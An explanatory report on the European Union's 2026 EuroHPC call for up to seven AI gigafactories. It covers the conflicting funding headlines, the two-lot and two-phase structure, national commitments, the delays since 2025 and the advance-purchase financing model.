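# The European Union's €5 billion for AI gigafactories

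## What the European Union announced on 30 July 2026

On 30 July 2026 the European Union opened a call for tenders for up to seven AI gigafactories, very large data centres for training and running AI models. The EU offered up to €5 billion, but only about €1 billion of that is firm. The other €4 billion depends on an EU budget for 2028–2034 that did not exist then. The call is run by the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), a joint body of the EU and a group of European countries. Until now it has mainly worked on public supercomputers.

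EuroHPC is looking for groups of companies, public bodies and investors to build and operate the sites. The winners pay for construction and running costs. EuroHPC and national governments contribute public money by promising in advance to buy a share of the computing time for researchers, public authorities and companies, which should make it easier for the builders to raise the rest. A bid may propose one site, several sites in one country, or linked sites in several countries. EuroHPC first set a deadline of 12 November 2026, which it later moved. According to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), EuroHPC will pick the winners in early 2027 and expects the sites to start operating within 18 months. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026) gave mid-2028 as the target, which leaves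 little room for delay.

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, explained in a statement the same day that access to computing power on this scale is "a strategic necessity for Europe as AI development accelerates". She also called the facilities "key to our technological sovereignty" (Bonini, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). The tender specifications, EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), define sovereignty as the EU's ability to master key technologies and to keep control and oversight of the sites. The underlying concern is dependence on foreign suppliers. ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026), an Associated Press story, cites a June 2026 Commission report that found the EU's five largest cloud providers were all American. The Commission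 warned in the report that such dependence exposes European data to foreign access and puts the continuity of services at risk.

The Associated Press wrote that the EU wants to close the AI gap with the United States and China, and Foo said much the same in a Reuters report, *EU aims for seven AI gigafactories with €10 billion plan*. The Commission's own announcement, *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe’s computing capacity*, focuses more on sovereignty and on Europe becoming "the AI Continent". Europe could gain sovereignty without closing the gap, since its hospitals and ministries could run their models on European soil and under European law while American companies went on building far larger sites. Whether Europe catches up also depends on how much the United States and China build, which the call does not determine.

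### Five, ten or thirty billion euros

News reports that week gave three different sums for the same announcement because they counted different payers. *IA : Bruxelles débloque 5 milliards d’euros pour rattraper Washington et Pékin* (Loupia, 2026) gave €5 billion. Reuters and the Associated Press gave €10 billion. *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* (Haeck, 2026) and *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) led with €30 billion.

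The €5 billion is the most that the EU would pay across all seven sites over the whole life of the contracts. National governments must at least match the EU's contribution, which brings the public total to €10 billion. The Commission reaches €30 billion by adding at least €20 billion that it hopes private investors will contribute. The €30 billion figure seems to have come from the Commission's own headline, because StorageNewsletter's *EU Launches AI Gigafactories Call to Boost Europe’s Computing Capacity* reprinted the announcement under a title that continues "and Unlock More than €30 Billion in Investment".

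That €30 billion is better read as a rough estimate of the programme's cost than as money already secured. EuroHPC JU estimates in the tender specifications that a single gigafactory will cost €4–5 billion or more, and seven at that price would cost €28–35 billion. The call does not secure the two-thirds that would come from private investors, though it offers them a large and reliable customer.

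Reports of the smaller sums were also misleading. Foo wrote that the EU "will fund" the sites with €10 billion, and the Associated Press described the EU as "offering" that amount, although half of it would come from national governments. Loupia used the verb *débloque* ("releases"), but the EU has released about a fifth of the €5 billion. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) correctly reported on the day of the announcement that the only firm EU commitment is around €1 billion. If national governments match it, as the rules require, the first stage will have about €2 billion in public money, one fifteenth of the largest headline figure.

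The gap between €1 billion and €5 billion exists because EuroHPC JU cannot commit money from a budget that the member states and the European Parliament have yet to agree. The EU plans its spending in seven-year blocks under a long-term budget, the Multiannual Financial Framework, and the current one covers 2021–2027. The gigafactory contracts would last six and a half years, well into the next period, but they legally commit the EU only to the part that falls under the current budget. In the specifications, EuroHPC JU describes every amount from 2028 onwards as "indicative". In the press release, it wrote that "the bulk of the funds" will come from the next long-term budget, but it did not mention that this budget had not been adopted, and it misprinted the dates as 2028–2035.

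### AI factories, gigafactories and the chips inside them

A modern AI model consists of billions of numbers. To train it, a computer repeatedly compares the model's predictions with enormous amounts of text, images or other data and adjusts the numbers slightly each time. For a large model, this is far more arithmetic than one chip could finish in a human lifetime. Developers therefore spread the work over thousands or tens of thousands of AI accelerators, chips built for this kind of calculation, and connect them with very fast networks so they work as one machine. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processors, or GPUs.

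Running a finished model, called inference, also takes accelerators. Each answer needs little computing, but a service with millions of users needs many chips for as long as it runs. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a particular job, usually takes much less computing than training from scratch. The call covers training, fine-tuning and inference, and the Commission argues that public intervention is needed because Europe has too little capacity for any of them. The European Commission's *AI Gigafactories* describes a "critical deficit in large-scale computing infrastructure" as a major bottleneck for European competitiveness.

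EuroHPC oversees 19 AI factories, computing centres built around its public supercomputers, where start-ups and smaller companies can get free support. The most powerful of these supercomputers is JUPITER, in Germany, which EuroHPC estimates at around 24,000 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022, so a newer and faster chip counts as several.

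EU law requires a gigafactory to have at least three to four times as many of the most advanced AI processors as the strongest AI factory. Three to four times JUPITER's total is 72,000 to 96,000 processors, and the call uses 75,000 and 100,000. Despite the name, gigafactories will not manufacture anything, and bidders have to buy the chips from other companies. Shelton (2026) wrote in *EU aims to build AI gigafactories of its own* that the facilities "will produce advanced AI processors", but the Commission had written that they will *combine* such processors with software, networks and data centres.

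### Two lots and two phases

EuroHPC divided the call into Lot 1, for four medium-sized gigafactories, and Lot 2, for three large ones. Each site is built in two phases. Phase 1 is the first installation, which the committed public money supports. Phase 2 is the expansion to full size, with public money that the EU has yet to grant. The specifications set a minimum for each phase.

| | Sites | Phase 1 minimum per site | Phase 2 minimum per site |
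|---|---|---|---|
| Lot 1 (medium) | up to 4 | 25,000 H100-equivalents | 75,000 H100-equivalents |
| Lot 2 (large) | up to 3 | 40,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |

The firm €1 billion is for Phase 1, and the Phase 1 figures in the table are below gigafactory size. A medium site would open with about the power of JUPITER, and a large one with less than twice that. Bidders must submit a binding plan for reaching full size, but the public purchases that would support the expansion depend on the uncertain €4 billion and the national money that goes with it. If the next budget provided nothing, the EU would have helped pay for seven sites, none of which had yet been required to reach the size that EU law sets for a gigafactory.

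The minimum of 100,000 chips per site applies only to the three sites in Lot 2, and only after Phase 2. Several press accounts omitted these distinctions. The Associated Press reported that the gigafactories "are planned to have at least 100,000 cutting-edge AI chips", which implies that the minimum applies to every site from the start. That would total 700,000 chips across all seven sites, but the required minimum is 220,000 H100-equivalents in Phase 1 and 600,000 in Phase 2.

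"Cutting-edge" is the other mistake, because the thresholds count H100-equivalents and the H100 is no longer a cutting-edge chip. EuroHPC JU says in the specifications that it chose the H100 only as a yardstick and expects bidders to install the newest hardware on the market. The number of physical chips could therefore be much lower than the figures in the table. For instance, if a new chip counted as four H100s, 25,000 of them would provide the 100,000 H100-equivalents needed for a large gigafactory at full size.

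The smaller centres must have at least 25,000 chips at first and 75,000 at a later date, and the larger ones at least 40,000 and then 100,000. Haeck reported these minimums as ranges. The Commission wrote that a Lot 2 site must begin with "up to twice as many" processors as the strongest AI factory, which sounds like a ceiling, but the specifications require at least 40,000 and set no upper limit. A consortium may build as big as it likes, though the EU will not pay more than the maximum for its lot. The call provides for at most seven sites, although Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU information site, announced "at least 7".

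### EuroHPC and the eighteen states

In January 2026, the Council of the EU adopted an amendment to EuroHPC's founding regulation that added gigafactories to its mandate, which allowed it to run this call. Before that, its job was supercomputers. Under the new rules, EuroHPC publishes the call, organises the evaluation with help from independent experts, and signs and manages the contracts on behalf of every government that buys computing time. The countries that belong to EuroHPC are called Participating States. Some are outside the EU, but the gigafactories must be on EU territory.

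Before the call opened, 18 of the 27 EU members signed a joint procurement agreement with EuroHPC, in effect promising to buy together. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* lists them by lot. Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain are backing the large sites. Czechia, Denmark, Finland, France and Poland are taking part in Lot 1, with Croatia, Estonia, Hungary, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia and Sweden as "contributing" countries. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* names only the first ten as places with potential sites, so the eight contributors will probably pay towards computing time in another country. The rules allow this, since two or more governments may pool the national share for one project.

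EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories*, guidance written for governments before the call, explains that by signing, a state undertakes to finance its share of any gigafactory that EuroHPC selects on its territory. If EuroHPC selects none there, the obligation lapses and the state pays nothing, although it may still buy computing time at a site elsewhere. Ten countries could host a gigafactory, but there will be at most seven sites, which EuroHPC expects to be spread over at least seven member states. Some of the ten could well have no gigafactory to finance at home.

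Agence Europe reported that, on the first day, the French government promised to order €100 million of computing capacity for its public administrations, research bodies and hospitals from whichever project wins in France. This equals the minimum national share for a medium site in Phase 1.

Nine member states had not signed when the call opened: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands, Romania and Slovenia. A state that commits no money takes no part in the joint purchase. A consortium that wanted to build in one of these states would also have lacked the host government's commitment that the regulation requires.

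## From the first promise to the call for tenders, February 2025 to July 2026

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, first promised AI gigafactories on 11 February 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris. The European AI Champions Initiative, a group of companies and investors, had pledged €150 billion for AI in Europe. In her speech (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*), von der Leyen announced that the EU would add €50 billion through a new initiative, InvestAI, to mobilise a total of €200 billion. This total was a target rather than a budget, because "mobilising" in EU finance usually means counting public money together with the private money it is supposed to attract.

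Von der Leyen compared the gigafactories to CERN, the particle physics laboratory in Geneva, where scientists from many countries share one large machine. She said researchers, entrepreneurs and investors would "join forces" at the new sites, and industries would pool their data. The comparison fits the later scheme poorly because governments fund CERN, while the gigafactories in the 2026 call are commercial data centres that have to find customers and support themselves.

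The European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), published the same day as the speech, included "a new European fund of €20 billion for AI gigafactories". The speech itself gave neither a budget nor a number of sites. According to ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches InvestAI initiative* (2025), the fund would finance four sites with around 100,000 "last-generation" (almost certainly meaning latest-generation) chips each, about four times as many as the AI factories had. By June Euronews (2025) was reporting four to five sites, and BeBeez's *European Commission receives 76 expressions of interest for AI gigafactories initiative* (2025) gave three to five in July.

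The EU did not have €20 billion to spend on gigafactories, although the word "fund" suggested that it did. Fortune (2025) reported at the time that the initial EU money would come from existing programmes. *The EU's (giga)factory strategy needs a Goldilocks approach* (2025), published in December by the think tank CEPS, described the €20 billion as public-private funding, a third of it public. If the EU and national governments split that third equally, as they later agreed to do, the EU's share was about €3.3 billion.

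### Seventy-six proposals

On 9 April 2025 the Commission and EuroHPC invited companies to say what they would like to build. By the 20 June deadline they had received 76 proposals for 60 sites in 16 member states, according to the European Commission's *Overwhelming response as 76 respondents express interest in the European AI Gigafactories* (2025). (A later Commission page gives the number as 77.) Data centre operators, telecoms companies, power suppliers, technology companies and investors responded, some from outside Europe. Virkkunen said they were ready to invest more than €230 billion, more than eleven times the announced fund. She added, as Euronews reported, that this "does not mean that all of them will materialise".

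Her caution was justified, because the proposals bound nobody, and a company that named a large sum had no duty to spend it. A bid in a public tender is different, because the buyer can accept it and the bidder then has to deliver at the price it named. In June 2025 the Commission had not published detailed technical requirements or said how much public money each site would get, and no government had committed to paying for a site.

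The Commission said that the responses were not formal applications, according to PYMNTS's *European Commission Reports ‘Very High Momentum and Interest’ in AI Infrastructure*, and EuroHPC JU lists the whole exercise under "consultations" in *AI Gigafactories Consultations*. In December 2025 the European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender, agreed to advise the respondents on turning their ideas into projects that banks would finance, as ERA Portal Austria (2025) reported.

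The Commission called the 2025 exercise a "call for expression of interest". EU law now uses the same phrase for the formal selection that began in July 2026, which is the only one of the two procedures that can lead to a contract.

### A legal mandate for EuroHPC

EuroHPC could not have acted on even a binding offer in June 2025, because it did not yet have a mandate for gigafactories. Its 2021 founding regulation had no adequate mechanism for supporting privately led sites several times larger than an AI factory.

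The Commission proposed an amendment to the EuroHPC regulation on 15 July 2025, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025). The European Parliament backed it with changes on 17 December, by 604 votes to 37. The Council, which represents the national governments, adopted the final text on 16 January 2026, and it took effect four days later.

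The Council must consult Parliament on this kind of law but need not follow its opinion, and it did not do so on the size of a gigafactory. Parliament wanted to define one as a facility "exceeding" 100,000 advanced AI processors, according to the European Parliament's *European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC)* (2025). The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) instead defines a gigafactory, without giving a number, as a "state-of-the-art large-scale facility" that can handle the whole life of very large AI models, from development to large-scale inference. The threshold of three to four times the strongest AI factory appears only in the preamble, as what the next generation of models "is expected to require". It therefore guides how the law is interpreted but is weaker than a legal minimum.

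That left EuroHPC free to set the minimum. Under Parliament's wording, a medium site with 75,000 processors would not have counted as a gigafactory, even after its expansion.

Under the Regulation, the builder of a gigafactory is a consortium, which can be a group of companies and public bodies under a joint agreement or a new company they set up for the purpose. The consortium must exist for at least five years. A Coordinator under EU control represents it and signs a hosting agreement with EuroHPC. An existing AI factory may also grow into a gigafactory, and the public money it has already received then counts towards the new limit.

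The EU may pay up to 17% of the capital cost of a site's computing infrastructure, and one or more Participating States must at least match what it pays. In its guidance for governments, EuroHPC JU also capped the national share at 17%, so public money can cover at most 34%. These percentages apply to the IT capital cost, which excludes the building and general site utilities.

For a site with €3 billion of chips, servers, networks and cooling, the EU could contribute up to €510 million, or 17%, and the host government would have to contribute at least as much. The consortium would have to find the other €1.98 billion and also pay for the land, the building and all running costs. The same rule explains the headline figure of the July 2026 call, since €5 billion is 17% of roughly €29 billion.

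The Council of the European Union allowed two forms of support. EuroHPC can pay towards the equipment and own a corresponding share of it for at least five years, or it can commit in advance to buying computing time of the same value. Either way, the public funders get access in proportion to what they pay. EuroHPC first planned to let each bidder choose between the two, but the final call offers only the advance purchase.

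### Why the call came late and the field shrank

In June 2025 the Commission planned to open the formal call in the fourth quarter of that year. This was never realistic, because the Commission had not yet proposed the law that EuroHPC needed, and the law then took six months to pass. By December the planned opening had slipped to early 2026, a delay that TelcoTitans' *EC’s AI Gigafactory timetable is already slipping* reported at the time. EuroHPC then told governments to expect "February 2026 or later". The date moved to May and then to July, and the call opened on 30 July.

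The missing mandate explains the delay only up to January. After that, EuroHPC still needed governments to sign the joint procurement agreement, and each had to find money for a site it might not get. Techzine's *EU’s €20B AI gigafactory plan faces growing backlash* reported in May 2026 that the need to raise 65% of the cost privately was already causing delays in some member states.

EuroHPC eased the demands on governments. The Regulation requires a state to give its commitment before the call opens. EuroHPC's early guidance allowed a provisional commitment only for states that had not yet adopted their 2026 budgets. By June, EuroHPC was telling bidders that all national commitments would be "indicative" at launch and become binding six weeks before the bidding deadline.

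The delay also left governments little time to use one possible source of money. The Regulation lets them pay their share from the Recovery and Resilience Facility, the EU's pandemic recovery fund, but only if they transfer the money to EuroHPC by 31 August 2026. Because the call came in July rather than February, they had one month instead of six to do so after seeing the final terms.

At the start of June 2026, Kyriasoglou, Volpicelli and Hernanz Lizarraga reported in Bloomberg's *EU's AI Data Center Plans Stumble Due to Delays, Funding Issues* that the plan was "floundering" and that some potential partners were losing interest. Their unnamed sources blamed uncertainty about demand and about when the subsidies would arrive. Dariusz Standerski, Poland's digital minister, told them that bidding would start in July instead of May, and that the EU would finance the projects in two phases,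 with funds earmarked in 2028 and 2030.

About 70 companies had shown interest in 2025, but only about ten groups were now likely to bid, according to The Next Web's *The EU’s €20 billion plan for five AI gigafactories is falling apart*, which retold the story on 2 June. At least two consortia were reconsidering whether to bid if the EU made the project much smaller.

Several large companies had become cautious:

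- The Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl, had cooled on the idea because of the long and complex tender, according to a person familiar with its business. It was already building a data centre south of Berlin without EU money.
- Deutsche Telekom would take part only if industry and government customers guaranteed demand, its chief executive Tim Höttges said.
- Telefónica was leading a Spanish consortium, but its chief operating officer said that it might hold only 10% to 15% of the joint venture.

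Maria Nowicka, a researcher at the Brussels office of the think tank Interface, said of the delays, "I think I've lost count". Interface's *EU's AI Data Center Plans Stumble Due to Delays, Funding*, a note on the article, contrasted the political enthusiasm with the Commission's failure to make its criteria clear.

The fall from about 70 responses in 2025 to ten bidders was partly due to mergers. The 2025 responses included several from the same country, sometimes from companies that later joined forces, while the ten bidders were national consortia, with no more than one per country. Other respondents dropped out, but the reports do not give separate figures for mergers and dropouts. Ten bidders would have made for a reasonable contest for five sites, but with seven sites, most of them win.

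### Seven sites instead of five

EuroHPC showed the new design to industry two weeks later, on 16 June 2026, in slides marked preliminary. EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026) already included the same seven sites, two lots and two phases as the final call.

| | Sites | Size of each site | Total investment | EU share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 4 | about 100,000 latest-generation chips | €20 billion | no figure |
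| December 2025 | 4 or 5 | no fixed size | €20 billion | about €3.3 billion (implied) |
| Early June 2026 (press reports) | 5 | about 100,000 chips | €20 billion | €4.1 billion |
| 30 July 2026 | up to 7 | at least 25,000 or 40,000 H100-equivalents, later 75,000 or 100,000 | about €30 billion | up to €5 billion, of which €1 billion is firm |

The €4.1 billion in the third row may be a mistake. Someone may have confused the gigafactory subsidy with the EU's whole contribution to EuroHPC under the current budget, which the Council of the European Union capped at €4.12 billion. That contribution also has to pay for supercomputers, AI factories and quantum computers.

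According to the slides, the firm €1 billion is for Phase 1, in which the EU sets aside €100 million for each of the four medium sites and €200 million for each of the three large ones. For Phase 2 it foresees another €400 million per medium site and €800 million per large site, which adds up to the uncertain €4 billion.

In early June, The Next Web had reported that only two of the five planned sites could receive money before 2028. €1 billion would cover roughly that many, since the EU's full share for a medium site is €500 million. EuroHPC could have supported two medium sites to full size and left the others until the next budget. Instead, it decided to start seven, although the money it had was not enough to finish any of them.

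### A retreat or a sensible first step

Critics saw the new design as a retreat. Euronews wrote on the day of the call that the Commission "initially appeared committed" to a €20 billion fund and then scaled back its commitments step by step, and that the phases are "largely down to a shortage of available funding". A senior Commission official did not really dispute the point about funding, saying "We cannot pre-empt the decisions about the next MFF" (the long-term EU budget) and describing the sum for the second phase as a best estimate.

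How far the plan shrank depends on the measure. The EU's maximum contribution, the number of sites and the total investment have all grown since December 2025, and the EU never had a €20 billion gigafactory budget to cut. The part of the plan that someone has promised to pay for is much smaller. In February 2025 a gigafactory was supposed to have about 100,000 of the latest chips. In July 2026 a medium site could open with a quarter of that number, counted in H100-equivalents.

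There is also a good case for building in stages. AI chips improve quickly, so a consortium that bought all its hardware in 2027 would own many ageing chips by 2030. Demand is uncertain too, as Höttges's condition shows, and a half-empty site with 25,000 chips loses less money than one with 100,000. EuroHPC JU planned for some of this in June. It wanted to review the technology, timing and price of each expansion before confirming it, and to let prices change under an indexation formula. Months earlier, in its guidance for governments, it had called a phased approach "absolutely acceptable" and "often expected" for projects of this scale.

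The phases in that guidance were different, because bidders were to propose them and the hosting agreement would bind the consortium to complete every phase that had public funding. EuroHPC planned no point between funded phases at which anyone could cancel the rest. By June EuroHPC had fixed the phases itself. The slides label the money for the first phase "Current MFF, secured", while the money for the second phase would be "activated upon availability of funds in next MFF".

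So the first phase ends exactly where the current budget does. If the main purpose had been to limit risk, one would expect expansion to depend on something like how many customers a site had found or how well it ran. EuroHPC may consider such things when it reviews an expansion, but its written condition is that money is available. The documents therefore mostly support the critics on the phases. Staging has real advantages, and EuroHPC would probably have allowed it anyway, but lack of money decided where the first phase ends.

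Euronews cited strong interest from industry and the wish for a reasonable geographical spread as reasons for having seven sites. Lack of money does not explain the number, since a shortage would normally lead to fewer sites. The reasons Euronews cited are as much political as technical. Seven sites that start small give more governments a reason to pay their half than two complete sites would have.

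Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, had objected to this approach before the number went up. According to The Next Web, he said the programme was "kind of thought at a national level, which is completely stupid", and that such a project had to be European-wide and much larger. Mistral was nevertheless in talks to join a €10 billion French bid.

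## Where the €5 billion comes from and when it is paid

EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) sets two maximum amounts for each of the seven sites, one for its first phase and one for its expansion. The €5 billion is the sum of these amounts.

| | First phase (firm) | Expansion (conditional) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four medium sites | 4 × €100 million = €400 million | 4 × €400 million = €1.6 billion | €2 billion |
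| Three large sites | 3 × €200 million = €600 million | 3 × €800 million = €2.4 billion | €3 billion |
| All seven | €1 billion | €4 billion | €5 billion |

Governments must at least match the EU's money for every site and phase. A project with sites in several countries gets EU money for only one project, divided among them. If it had 40,000 chips in one country and 10,000 in another, for example, four-fifths of the EU's first-phase money would go to the first site and one-fifth to the second.

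According to EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026), EuroHPC's current EU funding consists of €2.1 billion from Digital Europe, €1.7 billion from the research programme Horizon Europe and €300 million from the Connecting Europe Facility. The firm €1 billion is about a quarter of that total. The EU has not yet decided which programmes would supply the other €4 billion.

The firm amounts in the table are maximums, because the EU pays either that amount or 17% of the site's IT capital cost, whichever is lower. EuroHPC JU cannot select a site until the host government has made a firm commitment for the first phase. In November 2026 it moved the deadline for medium sites to February 2027 because some governments needed more time to finish their national budget procedures.

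### The conditions on the other €4 billion

EuroHPC can award the remaining money only after 31 December 2027, and EuroHPC JU attaches these conditions:

- The EU must adopt its 2028–2034 budget and the related spending programmes.
- It must set up a successor to EuroHPC.
- It must adopt a financing decision and a work programme.
- The money must be available in the EU's annual budgets.
- The consortium must have met the objectives and obligations in its contract.

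The builders control only the last of these. An agreement on the long-term budget would not be enough either, because the EU still decides each year how much it can spend. EuroHPC also needs a successor, so the body that signs the contracts in 2027 may not be the one that pays for the expansions.

EuroHPC nevertheless tells bidders to assume in their business plans that the EU will pay the full €400 million or €800 million for the expansion and that governments will match it. For a large site, the assumed public income is €1.6 billion, four times the amount firmly committed. A bank would probably lend against the first contract and give the second little weight.

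The rules protect builders from losing construction time if funding is late. A consortium has up to 12 months to complete the expansion, and that period starts only when the new funds are available and EuroHPC has formally begun the second phase.

### How the advance purchase works

In draft slides from 2025, EuroHPC JU proposed grants of up to 35% of the cost of the computing equipment, with the purchase of computing time as an alternative. The final call offers only the purchase of computing time, so the EU neither helps pay for construction nor acquires a share of the equipment.

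Each bidder quotes an hourly price per chip for each type it offers. EuroHPC signs two contracts with each winning bidder: a framework contract with general terms for the whole project, and a first purchase contract with a fixed budget. The EU and the governments then receive computing time worth that amount. They may allocate the hours to users or resell them, according to the preliminary June slides.

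The purchased hours include software and support. In the first phase of a medium site, half of the hours are for managed platforms on which developers can build and train models, and half are for ready-made services, such as access to models that the site already runs. At a large site the split is 60 to 40. The software and support make an hour more expensive than use of the chip alone, but without them a town council or a small company could do little with the chip.

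The price in the first contract has to hold for its full length. For later contracts, EuroHPC will update it with a formula, so that it does not have to hold a new competition:

new price = 0.8 × old price × change in inflation × change in compute prices + 0.2 × old price

The inflation figure gives equal weight to producer prices for electronics and for energy. The compute figure follows what cloud companies charge to rent three advanced chips, one each from Nvidia, AMD and Google. If the inflation index rose by 10% and rental prices halved, the new price would be 64% of the old one (0.8 × 1.1 × 0.5 + 0.2). The public buyers would get most of the benefit of cheaper computing, but only for the expansion. The formula could also produce a higher price if rental prices rose, although EuroHPC JU promises elsewhere in the same document that the price per unit of performance will not exceed the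 original.

### From signature to the last payment

The framework contract lasts six and a half years, with up to 18 months to build the first phase and then five years of service. The right-hand column gives the dates if EuroHPC signs in mid-2027.

| Step | Time allowed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC signs the framework contract and the first purchase contract | – | mid-2027 |
| The site is ready and passes a technical audit | up to 18 months after signature | by the end of 2028 |
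| Public buyers pay for first-phase computing time | five years from opening | until the end of 2033 |
| EuroHPC signs a contract for the expansion | when new funds are available | 2028 or later |
| The consortium completes the expansion, and EuroHPC audits it | up to 12 months after the second phase begins | 2029 or later |

According to the slides, a consortium can bill at the end of each quarter for the services it delivered in that quarter. The first public payment would therefore arrive some months after the site opened, so a consortium that built faster would be paid sooner. In this example, the first payment could come as late as spring 2029.

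This also means that the EU would pay most or all of the "firm" €1 billion after 2027, although the money comes from the 2021–2027 budget. The EU budget separates committing money from paying it. EuroHPC commits the €1 billion under the current budget and pays it out over the following years, so the first phase does not depend on the budget talks.

The expansion has a less obvious time limit. EuroHPC can sign new purchase contracts until the framework contract expires, and according to the slides, those contracts may run for up to two years after that. If the public buyers want five full years of service from the expansion, it would have to open within about three and a half years of the original signature, or by the end of 2030 in the example. A long delay in the next budget would leave less time to spend the money.

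### The 17% limit

The EU may pay up to 17% of a gigafactory's IT capital cost. EuroHPC JU includes in this cost the accelerators and other processors, memory and storage, the network, the racks with their cooling and power components, the software needed to start operating, and the one-off cost of a fibre connection to an internet exchange point. It excludes building and running costs, site preparation and VAT.

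The limit applies separately in each phase. To receive the EU's maximum payment, a consortium must spend that amount divided by 0.17 on equipment.

| | Maximum EU payment | IT capital cost needed |
|---|---|---|
| Medium site, first phase | €100 million | €0.59 billion |
| Medium site, both phases | €500 million | €2.9 billion |
| Large site, first phase | €200 million | €1.2 billion |
| Large site, both phases | €1 billion | €5.9 billion |
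| All seven sites, first phase | €1 billion | €5.9 billion |
| All seven sites, both phases | €5 billion | €29.4 billion |

Subtracting the €10 billion of public money from the last figure, €29.4 billion, leaves €19.4 billion, very close to the €20 billion that the Commission hopes to get from private investors. The Commission probably calculated the private share from the 17% rule rather than from investors' promises. If so, the €30 billion covers only equipment, and land, buildings and electricity would cost extra.

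Although the funding is split into public and private money, private investors and lenders would have to provide the whole €29.4 billion at first, plus the cost of the buildings. With a grant, a consortium building a large site could have used public money for up to a third of the €5.9 billion. Under the purchase model, it has to raise the full amount itself and receives the public money later as income. EuroHPC JU lets bidders include support from the InvestAI initiative and the European Investment Bank in their plans, which could provide part of the money needed upfront.

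Equipment spending at a large site may not reach €5.9 billion. If the whole site cost €5 billion, the higher figure in EuroHPC's estimate, the EU could pay at most €850 million, and only if all the money went on equipment, which is impossible.

The minimum sizes make the gap wider because they are measured in H100-equivalents, not physical chips. In EuroHPC's conversion table, one chip in Nvidia's Vera Rubin system equals 7.26 H100s, so about 13,800 of them would meet the minimum for a large site at full size. To draw the full €1 billion, the consortium would have to spend about €427,000 per chip, including its share of the servers, network and cooling. That is probably several times the real cost. If the cost were €100,000 per chip, the minimum site would need €1.4 billion of equipment, and the EU could pay at most about €234 million over both phases, including about €94 million of the €200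 million on offer in the first phase.

The sums seem to fit the 2025 plan better than the 2026 call, although the €100,000 is only an assumption and a consortium can build far more than the minimum. For 100,000 physical chips, €5.9 billion comes to €59,000 each, a believable price for a modern chip and the equipment around it. EuroHPC appears to have switched to counting in H100-equivalents without reducing the budget to match. The EU may never pay the full €5 billion, even if the next budget provides it, unless the large consortia build several times the required minimum or equipment turns out to be very expensive.

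### What the first €400 million buys

If a large site spends enough to receive the full first-phase amount, the EU and the host government would pay €400 million over five years, or €80 million a year. How much computing they get depends on the price, which bidders have yet to name. At an assumed €1.50 per H100-equivalent per hour, €80 million buys 53.3 million hours a year. That equals about 6,100 H100-equivalents running day and night, or 15% of the first 40,000.

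The public share depends heavily on the price. It would be 23% at €1.00 and under 8% at €3.00. It would also be smaller if the consortium built more than the minimum.

At €1.50, the public money committed across all seven sites would buy about 30,000 H100-equivalents, somewhat more than JUPITER, Europe's strongest AI factory, has. If the EU and governments later paid the full amount for the expansion at the same price, their share of a large site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be about 30%.

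Public users can concentrate their hours in one block. Fifteen percent of a year is 55 days, so in theory they could use the entire site for that long to train one very large model. But EuroHPC asks the consortium to provide such a block only "on a best-efforts basis" and by mutual agreement. The block might not be available if another customer had already reserved the chips.

On the same numbers, the site would earn about €526 million a year if every chip were rented all year at €1.50 an hour, and €446 million of that would have to come from other customers. The public money alone would not cover the equipment, which would cost about €235 million a year if the consortium spread €1.2 billion over five years without interest.

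### The case for buying in advance

The main argument for an advance purchase is that it helps the builder borrow. Gridless Compute's *On the Bankability of Things* (2026) compares such deals to the contracts that finance power plants. A utility promises to buy the electricity for many years, and banks lend to the builder because they trust the utility to pay. For AI data centres, the buyer is often a large cloud company with a good credit rating. In the gigafactory scheme, the buyers would be the EU and national governments, which are among the customers most likely to pay.

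The purchase also protects taxpayers. If construction runs late, goes over budget or fails, the consortium and its lenders bear the loss, and the public buyers owe nothing for a site that never opens. With a grant, the public funders might have had to recover money that the builder had already spent. The buyers also keep some power over the operator after the site opens, because it can bill only for services it has delivered.

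It is less certain how much easier borrowing becomes. At the assumed price, the public contract fills only 15% of a large site, and a bank will want to know who will use the rest. *Built for Purpose?* (Hess and Sieker, 2025) says a gigafactory could pay for itself by serving either one or a few AI developers that need enormous amounts of computing, or many smaller customers. Open Future's *Who Controls Europe's AI Future?* (2026) calls the second option more plausible, because Europe has too few AI developers that are large enough. Many small customers are harder to sign up before a site exists, so the public contract would help but would be far from sufficient.

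Some lenders do not require customers in advance. Matt Dunn, a partner at the law firm Clifford Chance, says in the firm's *GPU infrastructure* (2026) that finance in Western Europe has begun to include sites "where capacity is not yet contracted for". Permits and grid connections are so scarce there that land with power is valuable in itself. But Dunn is talking about physical infrastructure. Most of what a gigafactory has to buy is chips, which lose value quickly, so its lenders have more reason to ask for guaranteed income.

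### The case against it

The first objection is that the EU will own none of the equipment. In February 2026, before the purchase was settled in the call, Open Future listed ownership, along with rules on governance and access, as a way to control dependence on technology suppliers. EuroHPC has given up ownership and now relies on the rules.

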